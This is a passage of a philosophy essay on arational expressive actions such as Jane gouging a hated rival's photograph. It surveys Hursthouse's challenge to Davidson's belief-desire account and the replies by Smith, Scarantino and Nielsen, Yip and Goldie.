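# Arational expressive actions and how emotions explain them

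## Hursthouse's case for actions done from emotion and for no reason

Arational actions are things people do intentionally, in the grip of an emotion, and for no reason. The philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse named them in her 1991 article "Arational Actions" in *The Journal of Philosophy*, and philosophers of action and emotion have argued over them since. In the now-standard example from her article, Jane, who hates Joan, tears at a photograph of Joan and gouges out the eyes.

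Jane seems to be gouging the eyes out of Joan's photograph intentionally but without a purpose. Unlike a sneeze, the gouging is under her control. She chose this photograph, is aiming at the eyes, and could stop to answer the telephone. But she doesn't think that Joan, who is miles away, will feel anything. If she only wanted to get rid of the photograph, she could put it in the bin. She is alone, so she isn't making a point to anybody. Hursthouse thought that Jane acts intentionally without a reason, and that the theory of action most philosophers held, on which nobody does, is therefore false.

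### Davidson's account of intentional action

Philosophers of action start from a contrast between what a person does and what merely happens to her. Switching on a light is an action, but shivering in a draught is not, though the body moves in both cases. In *Which emotional behaviors are actions?*, Müller and Wong list four marks philosophers usually use to identify actions: the agent has voluntary control over what she does, she pursues some end in it, she is aware of doing it, and she does it for what seems to her a reason. Running away in fear has all four. The person could stop if she chose, she is trying to escape, she knows that she is running, and she runs because running seems a good way to escape. She may also startle a bystander on the way. She does this too, but not for a reason, so the same behaviour can be intentional under one description ("running away") and not under another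 ("startling a bystander").

Donald Davidson, in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), gave the account of intentional action that became standard. Speaks (2009), in *Objections to Davidson's early causal theory*, puts it in the form of a definition. An agent does something intentionally if and only if there is some property F such that

- she has a pro-attitude towards actions that are F,
- she believes that what she is doing is F, and
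- this attitude and this belief cause her, in the right way, to do it.

"Pro-attitude" is Davidson's term for wanting, wishing, valuing and the like, though most writers just say "desire". In the stock example, which Scarantino and Nielsen (2015), in *Voodoo dolls and angry lions*, take from Michael Smith, John moves his finger against a light switch. He wants to light up the room and believes that moving his finger this way is a means of doing so. This belief–desire pair explains the movement. The words "in the right way" are needed because a belief and a desire can also cause a movement by accident. In Davidson's example, a climber wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope and believes that he could manage it by loosening his hold. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands slip. He did not let go intentionally, although the belief and desire caused the slip.

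The view that such a pair causes and explains every intentional action is known as the Humean model because it descends from David Hume. The model doesn't require the agent to consciously think about the belief and the desire. James Lenman, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2009), repeats Smith's example of a vain man who chooses a shop because it has a mirror, without the thought ever crossing his mind. So Hursthouse can't refute the model just by pointing out that Jane wasn't thinking about means and ends while gouging.

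Beliefs and desires differ in their direction of fit. A belief is supposed to match the world, so if John believes that the room is dark when it is light, his belief is mistaken. But if he wants the room to be light when it is dark, his desire is not mistaken, and it is the room that has to change. On the Humean model, an intentional action requires both a belief and a desire. Without his belief about the switch, John would not know how to make the room light, and without the desire, he would have no motivation to flip the switch.

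Hursthouse's claim is easy to misunderstand because "reason" can mean either a normative reason, which counts in favour of an action, or a motivating reason, which is what the person acts on. Lenman describes a man called Galahad who hates Paraguayans and wants to destroy them. He is sticking pins in the Paraguayan flag because a well-meaning acquaintance, hoping to make his hatred harmless, has persuaded him that this is the most efficient way to destroy them. Galahad has no normative reason to stick pins in the flag, but he has a motivating reason, and once we know it we understand what he is doing. A person can also have a normative reason for an action but act on a different reason. Lenman's other character, Lancelot, campaigns for the rainforest because he hopes to impress Guinevere. There is a good normative reason to save the rainforest, but it plays no part in why he campaigns.

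When Hursthouse says that Jane acts for no reason, she means that Jane has no motivating reason. Philosophers disagree about what a motivating reason is. Smith identifies it with the agent's belief–desire pair, a state of mind. Jonathan Dancy objects that people act on what they take to be facts about their situation. On his view, someone who flees a burning building does so because it is on fire, and not normally because of anything about his own psychology. Müller and Wong lean towards Dancy's view and infer that fear causes people to run but is not a reason for which anyone runs. The dispute makes little difference to Hursthouse, because she thinks that Jane has neither a suitable belief–desire pair nor any apparent fact about her situation that recommends gouging.

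Jane and Galahad would look almost the same from across the room, since each is jabbing something sharp into a representation of what he or she hates. Galahad fits Davidson's definition perfectly because he has a crazy belief about flags. Jane would fit it in the same way only if she had a similar belief about photographs, which she doesn't.

For a long time few people worried about such cases. Pacherie, in *The Role of Emotions in the Explanation of Action*, attributes this neglect to the aims of belief–desire theorists, who wanted to explain what makes rational actions rational and regarded emotional actions as outside the scope of that project. But Davidson's definition, as Speaks states it, covers all intentional action, sensible or not, so it has to cover Jane's action if it is intentional.

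Most emotions are about something. Hatred of a rival has the rival as its object, and whoever hates her evaluates her as awful. Grief at a mother's death has the death as its object, and the griever evaluates it as a loss. So one way to describe what is odd about Jane is that the object of her hatred is Joan, but she acts on a piece of paper. Not all of Hursthouse's cases have this feature. Someone who ruffles the hair of a child she loves is touching the person her emotion is about.

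### Hursthouse's examples and her three conditions

Hursthouse collected many examples and grouped them by emotion. The following come from the accounts of Scarantino and Nielsen, Speaks and Bennett (2016), in *Expressive Actions*, and from passages that Bloom (2010) quotes in *Explaining Emotional Outbursts*.

- Love or tenderness: rumpling someone's hair.
- Anger: kicking a door, or an appliance that won't work; throwing an "uncooperative" tin opener out of the window; smashing anything remotely connected with the person one is angry with.
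- Hatred: gouging holes in someone's picture.
- Joy or excitement: jumping up and down, running, leaping up to reach for the leaves on a tree.
- Grief: tearing at one's hair or clothes, caressing the clothes of the dead, rolling around in one's dead wife's clothes.
- Shame or fear: covering one's face in the dark, or one's eyes when they are already shut.
- Pride: puffing oneself up.

People ordinarily cover their faces to avoid being seen and their eyes to avoid seeing. In Hursthouse's examples, they cover their faces in the dark, where nobody can see them, and cover their eyes when their eyes are already shut. Neither gesture can serve its ordinary purpose in these circumstances, and this is obvious to the person making it. Since people still make these gestures, the ordinary purpose can't be what explains them.

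An action is arational, on her definition, when three things are true of it:

1. The agent does it intentionally.
2. The agent does not do it for a reason.
3. The agent would not have done it had she not been in the grip of an emotion.

Hursthouse's test for whether someone acted for a reason is whether a true sentence beginning "she did it in order to" or "she was trying to" shows the "favourable light" in which she saw her action, a phrase Hursthouse borrows from John McDowell. It is true that Jane was trying to get the eyes out, but this sentence fails the test because it only redescribes the gouging, without indicating what Jane might have thought was good about it.

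The requirement that the person would not have acted without the emotion separates arational actions from idle ones. Someone who doodles during a telephone call or whistles on the stairs may also have no answer when asked why, but she is not in the grip of an emotion. This requirement does not pick out arational actions without the other two, because many people who apologise for a good reason would not have done so without a pang of remorse.

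Hursthouse says that most instances of action types such as rumpling hair or kicking doors meet her conditions for arational action, though "not necessarily all". Scarantino and Nielsen mention a parent who rumples a child's hair believing that this is a way of expressing love. That parent acts on an ordinary belief–desire pair, so the action is not arational. The term "arational" therefore applies to particular actions, and the same gesture may be arational when one person makes it but not when another does. A man who kicks a door in order to open it is likewise no counterexample to Hursthouse's claim.

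Davidson's definition makes the belief–desire pair a necessary condition of acting intentionally, so Hursthouse can refute it with one intentional action that lacks the pair. Speaks points out that she needs only some cases of kicking an appliance without a suitable pair, and can allow that other cases have one. Her task is hard because each counterexample depends on a negative claim about somebody's mind. She has to show that Jane, for example, has no belief that would complete a suitable pair.

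Hursthouse argues that Jane plainly does not hold any belief that would give her a reason for her action. She allows that Jane wants to gouge out the eyes in Joan's photograph, or feels that she has to. But Jane has no belief connecting the gouging to something she values, and Hursthouse says that such a belief would have to be "something absurd", for instance that the photograph is Joan. Similarly, a man who kicks the refrigerator wants it to work, but to have a reason for kicking it he would also have to believe that a kick will mend it. The man in the example doesn't believe this, though some people do believe it of some refrigerators.

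Hursthouse leaves it a little unclear how much the desire explains. She says at one point that a desire explains such actions without the help of an appropriate belief. But she also says that merely being in the grip of the emotion "explains the action as much as anything else does". Scarantino and Nielsen take the second remark as her considered view, which would make "she was in the grip of hatred" a sufficient explanation by itself. On that reading, "she just wanted to" adds very little, since a bare desire to gouge holes in a photograph is as puzzling as the gouging.

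### The desire to express and the desire for pleasure

Hursthouse argues against two more sensible belief–desire pairs that a defender of Davidson might offer. The first is a desire to express the emotion and a belief that acting this way will express it. The second is a desire for pleasure or relief and a belief that acting this way will bring it.

Hursthouse objects to explaining these actions by a desire to express emotion, because in many cases there are no grounds for thinking that the agent has that desire. Someone who jumps in the air when her team scores did not first want to give her joy an outlet, or make it visible, and then choose jumping as the means. The proposal is tempting because the jump does express her joy, and it is easy to mistake what an action does for the agent's purpose in doing it. A man from Glasgow who asks for a coffee in London reveals where he grew up, but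 that isn't his purpose in asking.

"To express an emotion" can also mean different things. Bennett distinguishes venting, which is acting to relieve the emotion and regain some psychological balance, from communicating, which is acting to let other people know one's state of mind. The communicative reading fits Hursthouse's examples less well, because many of the people in them have no audience, such as someone who covers her face in the dark. Bennett rejects both readings as general accounts, arguing that people engage in expressive behaviour in some sense for its own sake. They may well foresee that it will calm them down or that others will notice, without acting for that purpose.

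Wanting to vent an emotion is close to wanting pleasure or relief, and Hursthouse again answers that we often can't ascribe the desire. People jump for joy without expecting the jump to please them. The grief cases seem to me to be clear examples too, because a widower who buries himself in his wife's clothes may feel worse for it and may know beforehand that he will.

Another difficulty with treating pleasure as the end is that any satisfaction Jane gets from gouging out the eyes depends on her already wanting to do it. A stranger with no feelings about Joan would get none. The satisfaction therefore can't be the source of the desire.

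Scarantino and Nielsen think Hursthouse is right to reject both belief-desire pairs, but they are less convinced by the conclusion she draws, because ruling out two candidates does not rule out all of them. In their view, these two were not even the most plausible. Michael Smith soon proposed another, a desire to gouge out the eyes together with a belief that one can do so just by doing what one is doing. They say Hursthouse needed a principled argument that no pair is necessary. This seems fair, since her case-by-case method is persuasive about the people in her examples but leaves Humeans free to look for other pairs.

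### The bull, and what "out of fear" means

According to Scarantino and Nielsen, Hursthouse accepts the Humean model for everyday emotional actions, such as running from a bull out of fear. The runner wants to stay alive and believes that running is a way to do so. Likewise, someone who slaps another person out of anger may want to punish him and believe that a slap will do that. Unlike Jane, both can say what end they are acting for.

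This fits awkwardly with Speaks's report that, late in the article, Hursthouse says her examples seem intuitively quite similar to cases such as fleeing from danger, for which many philosophers have thought the belief–desire account correct. If the cases are so similar, it is odd to explain them so differently. The two reports are compatible if she grants that the runner usually has the belief and the desire, but doubts that "he ran out of fear" was ever a way of talking about them.

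This reading fits another of her claims, that arational actions undercut a "false semantic theory" that supports the standard account. The theory seems to be about what certain explanations mean. On the standard account, explaining an intentional action by an appetite or an emotion is shorthand for a longer explanation that mentions a belief. "He ran because he was afraid" is one such abbreviation. A philosopher who accepts this will never recognize a counterexample. If told that somebody acted out of sheer fury, he will treat "out of sheer fury" as an abbreviation too and look for the missing belief, confident that there must be one.

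Jane's case is awkward for the philosopher because "she did it out of hatred" is true and informative, yet no sensible belief would fill it out. If that sentence can completely explain what Jane did, then sentences of that form are not generally elliptical, and he loses his general reason to expect a belief behind every one of them. The runner may still have such a belief, but we would have to learn that from facts about the runner rather than infer it from the form of the explanation.

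### Acting without seeing any good in it

Many philosophers hold that whoever acts intentionally sees some good in the action, a thesis known as the guise of the good. The thesis is modest in some ways, since the good may be slight, imaginary or outweighed. A smoker who lights a cigarette after resolving to quit acts against her own judgement, but she still sees the pleasure of smoking as a good.

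Hursthouse rejects the guise of the good, as she must, given her other claims. If Jane gouges out the eyes intentionally and sees no good in doing so, then it is possible to act intentionally without seeing any good in the action. Kieran Setiya also rejects the thesis in *Reasons without Rationalism* (2007), but he keeps more of the traditional picture. He allows that a person may act for a reason that she thinks explains her action but does not think justifies it. Hursthouse does not seem to require even a reason of this kind.

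This view makes such actions hard to understand. Monika Betzler, whom Bennett quotes, describes them as under the agent's control "yet not intelligible from the agent's point of view". Someone who cannot accept this can deny that the behaviour is intentional, or insist that the agent did see something good in it. Bennett does the latter, arguing that there are reasons for expressive actions which have nothing to do with means and ends.

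One could also say that the hatred itself makes gouging the photograph look good to Jane. She sees the point of it while she is furious and no longer does when she calms down. That may be right, but it leaves open what looks good to her about it, given that she doesn't confuse the photograph with Joan. If the only answer is that her hatred made it look good, then the hatred is again what explains the action, much as Hursthouse said.

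Acting for no reason does not by definition make Jane irrational. People act irrationally when they go against what they have reason to do, as when someone in a temper smashes a thing she loves. Ruffling a child's hair does not go against any such reason. Hursthouse chose "arational" to mean that an action is done for no reason, and she leaves open whether a given arational action is foolish, harmless or rather nice.

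### From blushing to ruffling hair

Everything so far takes for granted that Jane acts intentionally. Emotions show themselves in many ways that are not actions at all, and Bennett, following Hursthouse, arranges them on a scale. At one end are blushing and sweating, over which people have no voluntary control. Further along is smiling, which often happens by itself but which a person can stop or suppress. At the other end are the cases that interest Hursthouse. If we add actions such as fleeing and apologising, which Müller and Wong treat as uncontroversial, the scale looks like this:

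| Behaviour | Does the agent control it? | Does she pursue a further end in it? |
|---|---|---|
| Blushing, sweating | No | No |
| Smiling with pleasure | Partly: she can often suppress it | Usually not |
| Jumping for joy, gouging a photograph, ruffling hair | Yes, according to Hursthouse | No, according to Hursthouse |
| Running from a bull, apologising out of remorse | Yes | Yes |

Jumping for joy and gouging out the eyes in a photograph are under the person's control, like running from a bull, but serve no purpose, like blushing. They are troublesome because philosophers had grown used to control and purpose going together, and could treat them as two signs of the same thing.

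One obvious reply to Hursthouse is to classify her examples as something less than intentional actions. Bennett cites Joseph Raz, who doubts that people have as much control in some cases of expressive action as we suppose. This doubt has some force for violent emotions. A man who has just put his foot through a door may say that he found himself doing it, and we may believe him. If he is right, his kick was closer to a flinch than to an action, so it isn't a counterexample to any theory of intentional action.

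Bennett replies that, whatever we say about such cases, a person who ruffles a child's hair out of affection plainly controls what she is doing. Her behaviour may be impulsive without being involuntary. He adds that people learn much of this behaviour and that it varies with culture. Punching the air and yelling, for example, is a rather masculine way of expressing joy. This second point is weaker, because people also learn their accents, and most can't drop them at will. But the hair-ruffling example is enough for Hursthouse, who only needs there to be some arational actions. Raz's doubt, if sound, only makes the class smaller. What Jane does probably still counts as an arational action, since it takes some care to remove the eyes from a photograph.

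If no belief–desire pair makes these movements actions, we need another account of what does. Harry Frankfurt had offered one some years before Hursthouse wrote, in a different criticism of Davidson, and Speaks discusses the two critics together. Frankfurt held that what matters is whether the agent guides a movement while it is happening, whatever caused it. A driver coasting downhill, content with his speed, may never touch the controls, but the car is still moving under his guidance because he is ready to step in if something goes wrong. Jane's gouging seems to meet this standard, since she would take a firmer hold if the photograph slipped. Frankfurt reserved the term "intentional action" for movements that an agent undertakes more or less deliberately and self-consciously, so an outburst might not qualify. Still, on his account, someone who drops the belief–desire requirement can distinguish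 Jane's gouging from a sneeze.

### What the grip of an emotion explains

If Hursthouse is right so far, "because she was in the grip of hatred" can be a true and complete answer to why Jane did it. But we don't yet know how being in the grip of hatred explains what she did. Scarantino and Nielsen complain that Hursthouse never says what emotions are, and so treats them as "unexplained explainers".

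Part of the answer may be that the action fits a familiar pattern. As Bennett presents her view, jumping when the ball goes into the net is within the normal range of things to which joy leads. Explanations of this kind are respectable enough. Lenman's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions one that Richard Norman used in another context, that a cherry tree loses its leaves in autumn because that is what cherry trees do. Anyone who hears this learns that the tree is behaving normally, but not what happens inside it when the days get shorter.

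With emotions, the pattern itself is strange enough that we want further explanation. Someone who hates Joan would understandably want to do something to her. Jane instead damaged a photograph of Joan, knowing it was a photograph, and attacked the eyes in particular.

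## Whether a belief and a desire can explain these actions

Michael Smith thought Hursthouse had overlooked the most obvious belief–desire pair. A widower rolling around in his dead wife's clothes wants to roll around in them, and he believes he can do so by doing what he is doing. Jane wants to gouge the eyes out of Joan's photograph and believes that she is gouging them out. Smith can explain both actions without attributing an absurd belief or a secret aim of feeling better to either person, and he can explain every example on Hursthouse's list the same way.

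Davidson's definition allows this recipe, because its property F can be that of rolling around in these clothes. The recipe still looks like a cheat, because a belief about means usually connects two different things, as when John believes that pressing the switch will light up the room. The widower's belief connects the rolling only with itself. Hursthouse had already granted the desire in Jane's case by allowing that Jane wants to gouge out the eyes. She could hardly deny the belief, since Jane knows what she is doing.

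### Where grief comes in

In *The Possibility of Philosophy of Action*, a chapter first published in 1998, Smith (2004) begins with a man called Fred, who flicks a switch, lights up a room and thereby alerts a prowler. We might explain what Fred did by saying that he wanted to flick the switch, that he has an obsessive aversion to darkness, or that he didn't know about the prowler. Smith asks how such different explanations can all be true.

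Smith answers that the other explanations presuppose one in terms of a desire and a means-end belief, a point he summarises in *Ethics and the A Priori*, the collection that reprints the chapter. He illustrates this with ignorance. Fred alerted the prowler because he didn't know she was there, but he moved his finger because he wanted light and believed that the switch would provide it. His ignorance explains only why he went ahead with something that would also alert a prowler.

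In the widower's case, grief takes the place of ignorance. Smith concedes, in phrases that Scarantino and Nielsen quote, that the bare pair is "distinctly unsatisfying" and gives us "very little illumination". Anyone who wonders why a grown man is rolling around in a heap of dresses won't learn much from hearing that he wanted to. The puzzle is where he got such a desire. So Smith adds that the man is in the grip of grief, which by definition disposes people "to think, and to desire, and to do, all sorts of things". A grieving man tends to cry, to dwell on memories of his wife, and to look for things that remind him of her and hold them close. Wanting to roll around in her clothes fits in with the rest. (Peter Goldie doubted that hatred makes sense of Jane's desire in the same way.)

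On Smith's view, a belief and a desire make the widower's rolling in his dead wife's clothes an action, and grief explains why he has that belief and desire. Suppose another man falls asleep on his wife's clothes and rolls over in the night. He isn't acting, and Smith can say this is because no belief or desire of his caused the movement.

When Smith says that the widower acts for a reason, he means a motivating reason. Even a cat meowing at the door has one, since she is hungry and wants food, though Smith thinks she isn't sophisticated enough to have a normative reason. So Smith isn't praising the widower, whose motivating reason may be as simple as the cat's.

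### Whether grief is enough by itself

Kovach and De Lancey objected in 2005 that Smith's own description of grief makes the belief-desire pair superfluous. If grief disposes people to *do* all sorts of things, as well as to desire them, then the widower's grief is enough to explain why he rolls around in the clothes.

Scarantino and Nielsen supply Smith's answer, which is that grief alone can't explain why the rolling is an action and not something that merely happens to the widower. Grief also makes him cry, and crying usually isn't an action, so some other factor must distinguish the two. This seems right, but it doesn't follow that the other factor is a belief–desire pair. Frankfurt would say that the rolling is an action because the widower guides it while it goes on, whatever caused it.

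Yip (2021) reports in *Emotions as Modulators of Desire* that Kovach and De Lancey also found the belief-desire pair ad hoc. Whatever action an opponent proposes, Smith can credit the agent with a desire to do exactly that. If such a pair would fit any action, the fact that one fits Jane's action is no evidence that it caused her action.

Jane's action does depend on a belief, though. If she noticed halfway through that the photograph showed Joan's sister, she would probably stop, or go and find the right photograph. She would hate Joan as much as before, and only her belief about whose eyes she was gouging would have changed. An opponent of the Humean model could still say that her hatred responds to this information directly, without first producing a desire.

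Ordinary people apparently see the two kinds of explanation as compatible. *Emotions in lay explanations of behavior* describes preliminary studies in which people accepted emotions as causes of intentional actions and readily used beliefs and desires to explain emotional expressions. Smith would welcome this, since he wants to keep both kinds of explanation, but studies of how people explain behaviour can't establish what causes it.

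### The unemotional twin

Scarantino and Nielsen think that Smith's belief-desire pair is misleading as well as superfluous. In their view, a theory of emotional action should explain both why the behaviour is an action and why it is emotional. They claim that the pair gives us the wrong expectations about particular marks of emotional action.

One is urgency, since people acting from emotion would rather act now than later. The psychologist Nico Frijda describes them as hurrying to complete the action and expecting to gain something from doing so. The urge can persist even after the action has achieved its apparent goal, and DeLancey calls an action that continues past this point "postfunctional."

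People acting on an emotion also use only part of the information available. Sometimes the emotion doesn't respond to what they believe, as when a man with a phobia of snakes backs away from a picture of one, though he knows the picture is harmless. They may also act without thinking and pick a bar fight with somebody much stronger. Finally, emotions distort what people notice, remember and infer. Scarantino, in *The Motivational Theory of Emotions* (2014), imagines someone who wakes in a burning house, forgets that it is freezing outside and leaves without a coat, or who mistakes the crackling of the fire for human screams.

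An angry man also undergoes bodily changes that he doesn't choose. Whether he hits a person or kicks a door, he tends to stare, lower his eyebrows and bare his teeth, and his heart beats faster.

The objection, which Scarantino calls the Unemotional Twin Action Problem, is that any belief–desire pair we propose as the cause of an emotional action could also cause an action without these marks. Scarantino and Nielsen imagine a John who has a fetish for his dead wife's clothing and regularly rolls around in it, feeling no grief and, by stipulation, no other emotion. He wants to roll around in the clothes and believes that he can do so by doing just what he is doing. Smith ascribed the same pair to the grieving widower, so the pair can't be what makes the widower's action emotional. It doesn't help to add that grief caused the pair in one man and a fetish caused it in the other. If the pair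 produces the action, and both men have the same pair, it is hard to see why their actions should differ.

Smith could accept much of this. He introduced the belief-desire pair to explain why the rolling is an action, and the fetishist's rolling is an action too. He never claimed that the pair would explain the tears. The fetishist example shows that the Humean model is incomplete, but not that it is false.

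Two of their other cases are stronger, because the belief-desire pair seems to predict the wrong behaviour. In one, from DeLancey, a vicious dog has attacked a man's daughter. The man shoots the dog in a rage and keeps shooting long after it is clearly dead. If he were acting on a desire to kill the dog and a belief that shooting would kill it, he should stop once he sees that it is dead.

In the other case, a man believes that heavy snow may bring down his roof and wants to get his family to safety. If only this belief and desire moved him, we would expect him to estimate the danger, gather his family and the essentials, find the best exit and leave, hurrying only as much as the danger required. A frightened man may instead sweat and tremble, forget the children's coats, mistake an ordinary crack for a sign of collapse, trip over things and scream contradictory orders.

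The dog case is a weaker objection to Smith than it looks. Scarantino and Nielsen assume that the man wants to kill the dog, but Smith's account would give him a desire to shoot it, which he can keep satisfying as long as he has bullets. The roof case is harder for Smith to explain, because the frightened man does want his family to be safe but pursues this badly, in a way that neither the belief nor the desire would lead us to expect.

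### Whether emotional desires are just stronger

A natural reply is that the frightened man's desire is stronger than a calm man's would be. Marks suggested in 1982 that emotions involve very strong desires, and that someone with such a desire may well reason hastily or stumble because he isn't watching his feet. He thought physiological changes also go naturally with strong desires.

Scarantino and Nielsen answer that we have no grounds for thinking the emotional desire is always stronger. The grieving John and the fetishist John both end up rolling around in the clothes, so in each man the desire to do so was stronger than any competing desire. The fetishist may feel his desire as violently as the grieving John does, picture its object as vividly and get as much pleasure from satisfying it. One could also imagine a single John who has both desires, each for a different garment, and can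 rescue only one garment. Scarantino and Nielsen think it is far from clear which he would save. A Humean who insists that the grieving desire must be stronger because it is emotional makes the claim true by definition without explaining anything.

Scarantino makes the same point with another example. Regular Matt works in a bank. Twin Matt is like him in every relevant respect, except that military training has taught him not to become afraid. They are visiting a circus after hours when they find that a tiger has escaped. Both want to get away from it, both believe that running will get them away, and both run.

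Twin Matt remembers where the nearest exit is, moves quickly towards it and picks up a small child on the way. When he finds the door locked, he recalls from a documentary that it is best to stand still and not look at the tiger, so he stands there holding the child. Regular Matt trembles and sweats, forgets the exit he has just come through, mistakes a shadow for a second tiger and tramples the child. He eventually reaches a distant exit and finds it locked too. He also remembers the documentary, but he can't bring himself to stand still, and he climbs a small tree well within the tiger's reach.

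Scarantino directed this example at philosophers who identify emotions with beliefs and desires, but it also bears on Smith's view. On the usual Humean understanding, one desire is stronger than another if the person acts on it when he can't act on both. Both Matts wanted to get away more than they wanted anything incompatible with it, so Scarantino concludes that the strength of their desires can't explain the difference between them.

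That conclusion seems too quick, because stipulating that the two men start with the same belief and desire doesn't settle what else they want, or how much. They soon do different things, and a Humean will ask which desires they were acting on by then. At the locked door, both remember the advice to stand still, but only Twin Matt follows it. By Scarantino's own test, then, some desire in Regular Matt is stronger than the desire that would have kept him still.

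### Emotions that change what people want

Yip builds a defence of the Humean model on this gap. He agrees with its critics that emotions are not just beliefs and desires, but he thinks they motivate people chiefly by changing their desires. An emotion can produce a new desire, or strengthen or weaken an old one. The altered desires then combine with the person's beliefs and lead to action in the ordinary way. Yip calls this modulation. He thinks it has precedents, since pain also interrupts what people are doing and redirects them to deal with the pain.

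Suppose Matt sees the tiger as dangerous. According to Yip, this appraisal causes bodily reactions, such as tense muscles and a surge of adrenaline, and changes what Matt wants. He acquires a desire to move away from the tiger and perhaps to shout for help, while his desire to look brave in front of someone he admires may fade.

Every emotion also has a function, a result it serves to bring about, which Yip calls its relational aim. For fear, that result is safety. On Yip's view, fear directly produces whatever desires have become associated with it, either in the evolution of the species or in Matt's own life, rather than making Matt want safety and leaving him to figure out how to get it. The desire to move away from a frightening thing is probably innate, while the desire to reach for one's phone obviously isn't. Yip suspects that even the desire for safety may be learned, because safety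 is a rather abstract idea.

Usually a person becomes safe by moving away from the danger. The two come apart if the only exit is behind the tiger, or if the best way to survive is to avoid the tiger's eyes and make no sudden movements, as the documentary advises in Yip's version of the story. Regular Matt then has one desire that favours running and another that favours keeping calm, and Yip's proposal is that fear has made the desire to move away the stronger of the two. This is how he accounts for the marks of emotional action:

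- *Bodily changes.* Fear causes the trembling and sweating directly, alongside its effects on desire. Yip doesn't have to derive them from the belief–desire pair, and Twin Matt lacks them because he isn't afraid.
- *Urgency.* Perhaps the content of the desire is to get away as soon as possible. Yip also offers an explanation that doesn't build haste into the content. People deliberate in order to weigh their desires and to work out what would satisfy them. Regular Matt has one overwhelming desire and is certain that moving away from the tiger will satisfy his desire to move away from it, so he has little to deliberate about.
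- *Partial access to information.* Yip borrows from Neil Sinhababu the idea that a desire draws attention to whatever a person associates with it, and draws more the stronger it is. Regular Matt's attention goes to the tiger and the routes leading away from it, which leaves little for remembering the exit or the documentary.

Scarantino adds that emotional behaviour is flexible only within limits. Fear can make a person run, freeze, shut a door or make a phone call, but it won't make him pet the tiger. We need to explain why these limits can hold even when they harm him, as when Regular Matt remembers the advice and still can't follow it. If his beliefs and desires can all combine with one another, his desire for safety should combine with his belief about how to be safe. Yip replies that they do combine to favour one action, but Matt does another because a stronger desire favours it.

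The same explanation works for the man under the snow. He may most want to get out from under the roof, and his desire to bring everybody out warmly dressed has little hold on his attention. It may also work for the two Johns, although Yip doesn't discuss them. He suggests that sadness weakens many desires so that people can cope with loss. If so, the grieving John has probably lost interest in dinner and in his friends, while the fetishist has not, even if their desires to roll around in the clothes are equally strong. Yip could attribute any remaining difference, such as the tears, to the bodily effects of grief.

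Yip may seem to infer the strength of each desire from the behaviour. We say that Regular Matt's desire to get away was stronger because he ran, and we could have said the opposite if he had stood still. This suspicion is fair, but Yip gives separate grounds for thinking that emotions act through desires. Suppose a burly man has just stolen your money, and you are both angry with him and afraid of him. Anger makes you want to punch him and fear makes you want to get away. You need to recognise that punching him would put you in more danger, and a system in which all beliefs and desires can interact is well suited to that. Yip also cites a review by Moors, Boddez and De Houwer (2017), who argue that much behaviour that looks like an automatic response to a stimulus is directed at a goal. In most of the rigorous studies they discuss, changing the value of an outcome, or how likely the behaviour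 was to produce it, changed the behaviour. This makes Yip's view more credible, but it is only indirect evidence about outbursts like Jane's, and he himself calls the truth of the Humean model an empirical matter.

### Jane's desire and its history

In Yip's version of the example, Jane is angry with Joan. Her anger makes her want to tear at the photograph, and she does. She has no desire to express her anger and no theory about how best to do it, so this explanation avoids Hursthouse's complaint about crediting people with motives they don't have.

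Yip adds to Smith's account an explanation of why anger should produce this desire in particular. Growing up, people learn that they mustn't attack those who anger them, and some turn to substitutes. Attachment theorists have suggested that children anxious about being apart from a parent may cope by using a symbolic substitute. Gender expectations may also play a part, since Sabine Döring has remarked that tearing at a photograph is a particularly feminine response to anger. If someone makes the same choice in the same kind of situation often enough, the situation may come to elicit the desire by itself. Jane doesn't have to think about any of this while she is gouging, because it explains how she came to have the desire and isn't part of her reasoning.

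Yip says that this answers the charge of being ad hoc, because we can check such a story against the person's past. We can in principle, but he doesn't report doing so for anyone, and Jane may never have attacked a photograph before. If she hasn't, he would have to say that she had learned something more general, perhaps a desire to damage things that stand for people who have wronged her. That desire and the belief that the photograph is of Joan would make a perfectly good belief–desire pair, but the desire would be nearly as strange as the action it explains.

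Wiegman (2020) doubts that Jane is acting on a desire at all. A desire should stop producing behaviour once the person registers that she has got what she wanted. An apology from Joan would perhaps satisfy Jane's anger, but tearing up a picture won't get her one, so the urge may persist after she has finished. Yip replies that Wiegman confuses what would satisfy the anger with what would satisfy the desires it produces. If Jane wants Joan to be humiliated in front of her colleagues and brings this about, that desire is satisfied, but she may still be furious.

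Yip adds that some desires are for an activity to go on. Jane may want to be destroying things connected with Joan, and if so, she will look for more of them after she finishes with the photograph. This would also cover the man with the dead dog, if he wants to be shooting it. But then no change in the dog can satisfy his desire for good, and we would probably have to mention his ammunition or his rage to explain why he stops.

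### What is left of the Humean model

Yip argues that every emotional action still comes from a desire and a belief, so we can't explain it by the emotion and its aim alone. He points to self-defeating actions, such as Regular Matt climbing a tree that the tiger can reach. The aim of fear is safety, but climbing doesn't make Matt any safer. We understand why he climbs only when we learn that he wants above all to get away from the tiger and believes that climbing will take him further from it.

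But the belief–desire pair now explains less than Smith thought. For Smith, we mention grief to say where the pair came from, because the explanation would be unhelpful otherwise. In Yip's theory, the emotion also controls the relative strength of the person's desires, what she attends to and how her body reacts. Yip accepts that a belief–desire pair is necessary but not sufficient to make some emotional actions intelligible. He also allows that the emotion's aim and the person's history may be crucial to understanding her as an agent.

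Part of Hursthouse's conclusion also still holds. Jane has a motivating reason in the sense that Smith's cat does, so if that is what acting for a reason means, Hursthouse was wrong to say that Jane acts for none. But Hursthouse's test was whether we can find a favourable light in which Jane saw the gouging, and neither Smith nor Yip provides one. Yip describes desires as representing how the world should be, but he explains this by what desires do, such as persisting when the world fails to match them. Jane's desire could do all of that without her seeing anything good in a photograph with no eyes.

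## Goldie on expressing an emotion and acting on a wish

Peter Goldie accepted Smith's belief–desire pair but thought it didn't explain enough. Yip, in *Emotions as Modulators of Desire*, quotes his complaint that the pair leaves it unclear why hatred should make anyone want to do something as "bizarre" as scratching the eyes in a photograph. In *Explaining expressions of emotion*, Goldie (2000) proposed that some of these actions express a wish, an idea also found in his book *The Emotions*. On this view, Jane's hatred makes her want to scratch out Joan's own eyes, but she isn't going to do that, so she attacks the photograph instead.

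### Reasoned actions and expressions

Goldie holds that people can act out of an emotion without expressing it. A man who jumps over a gate in fear of a bull wants to get away from the bull and believes that jumping the gate will help. In another of Goldie's examples, Jim insults Jane, who stews for a while and then hits him to get back at him (retold in Sheredos 2009, *Motivating Emotional Content*). Both are reasoned actions, in which someone takes a means to an end, so Goldie, like Hursthouse, is content to explain them with an ordinary belief–desire pair.

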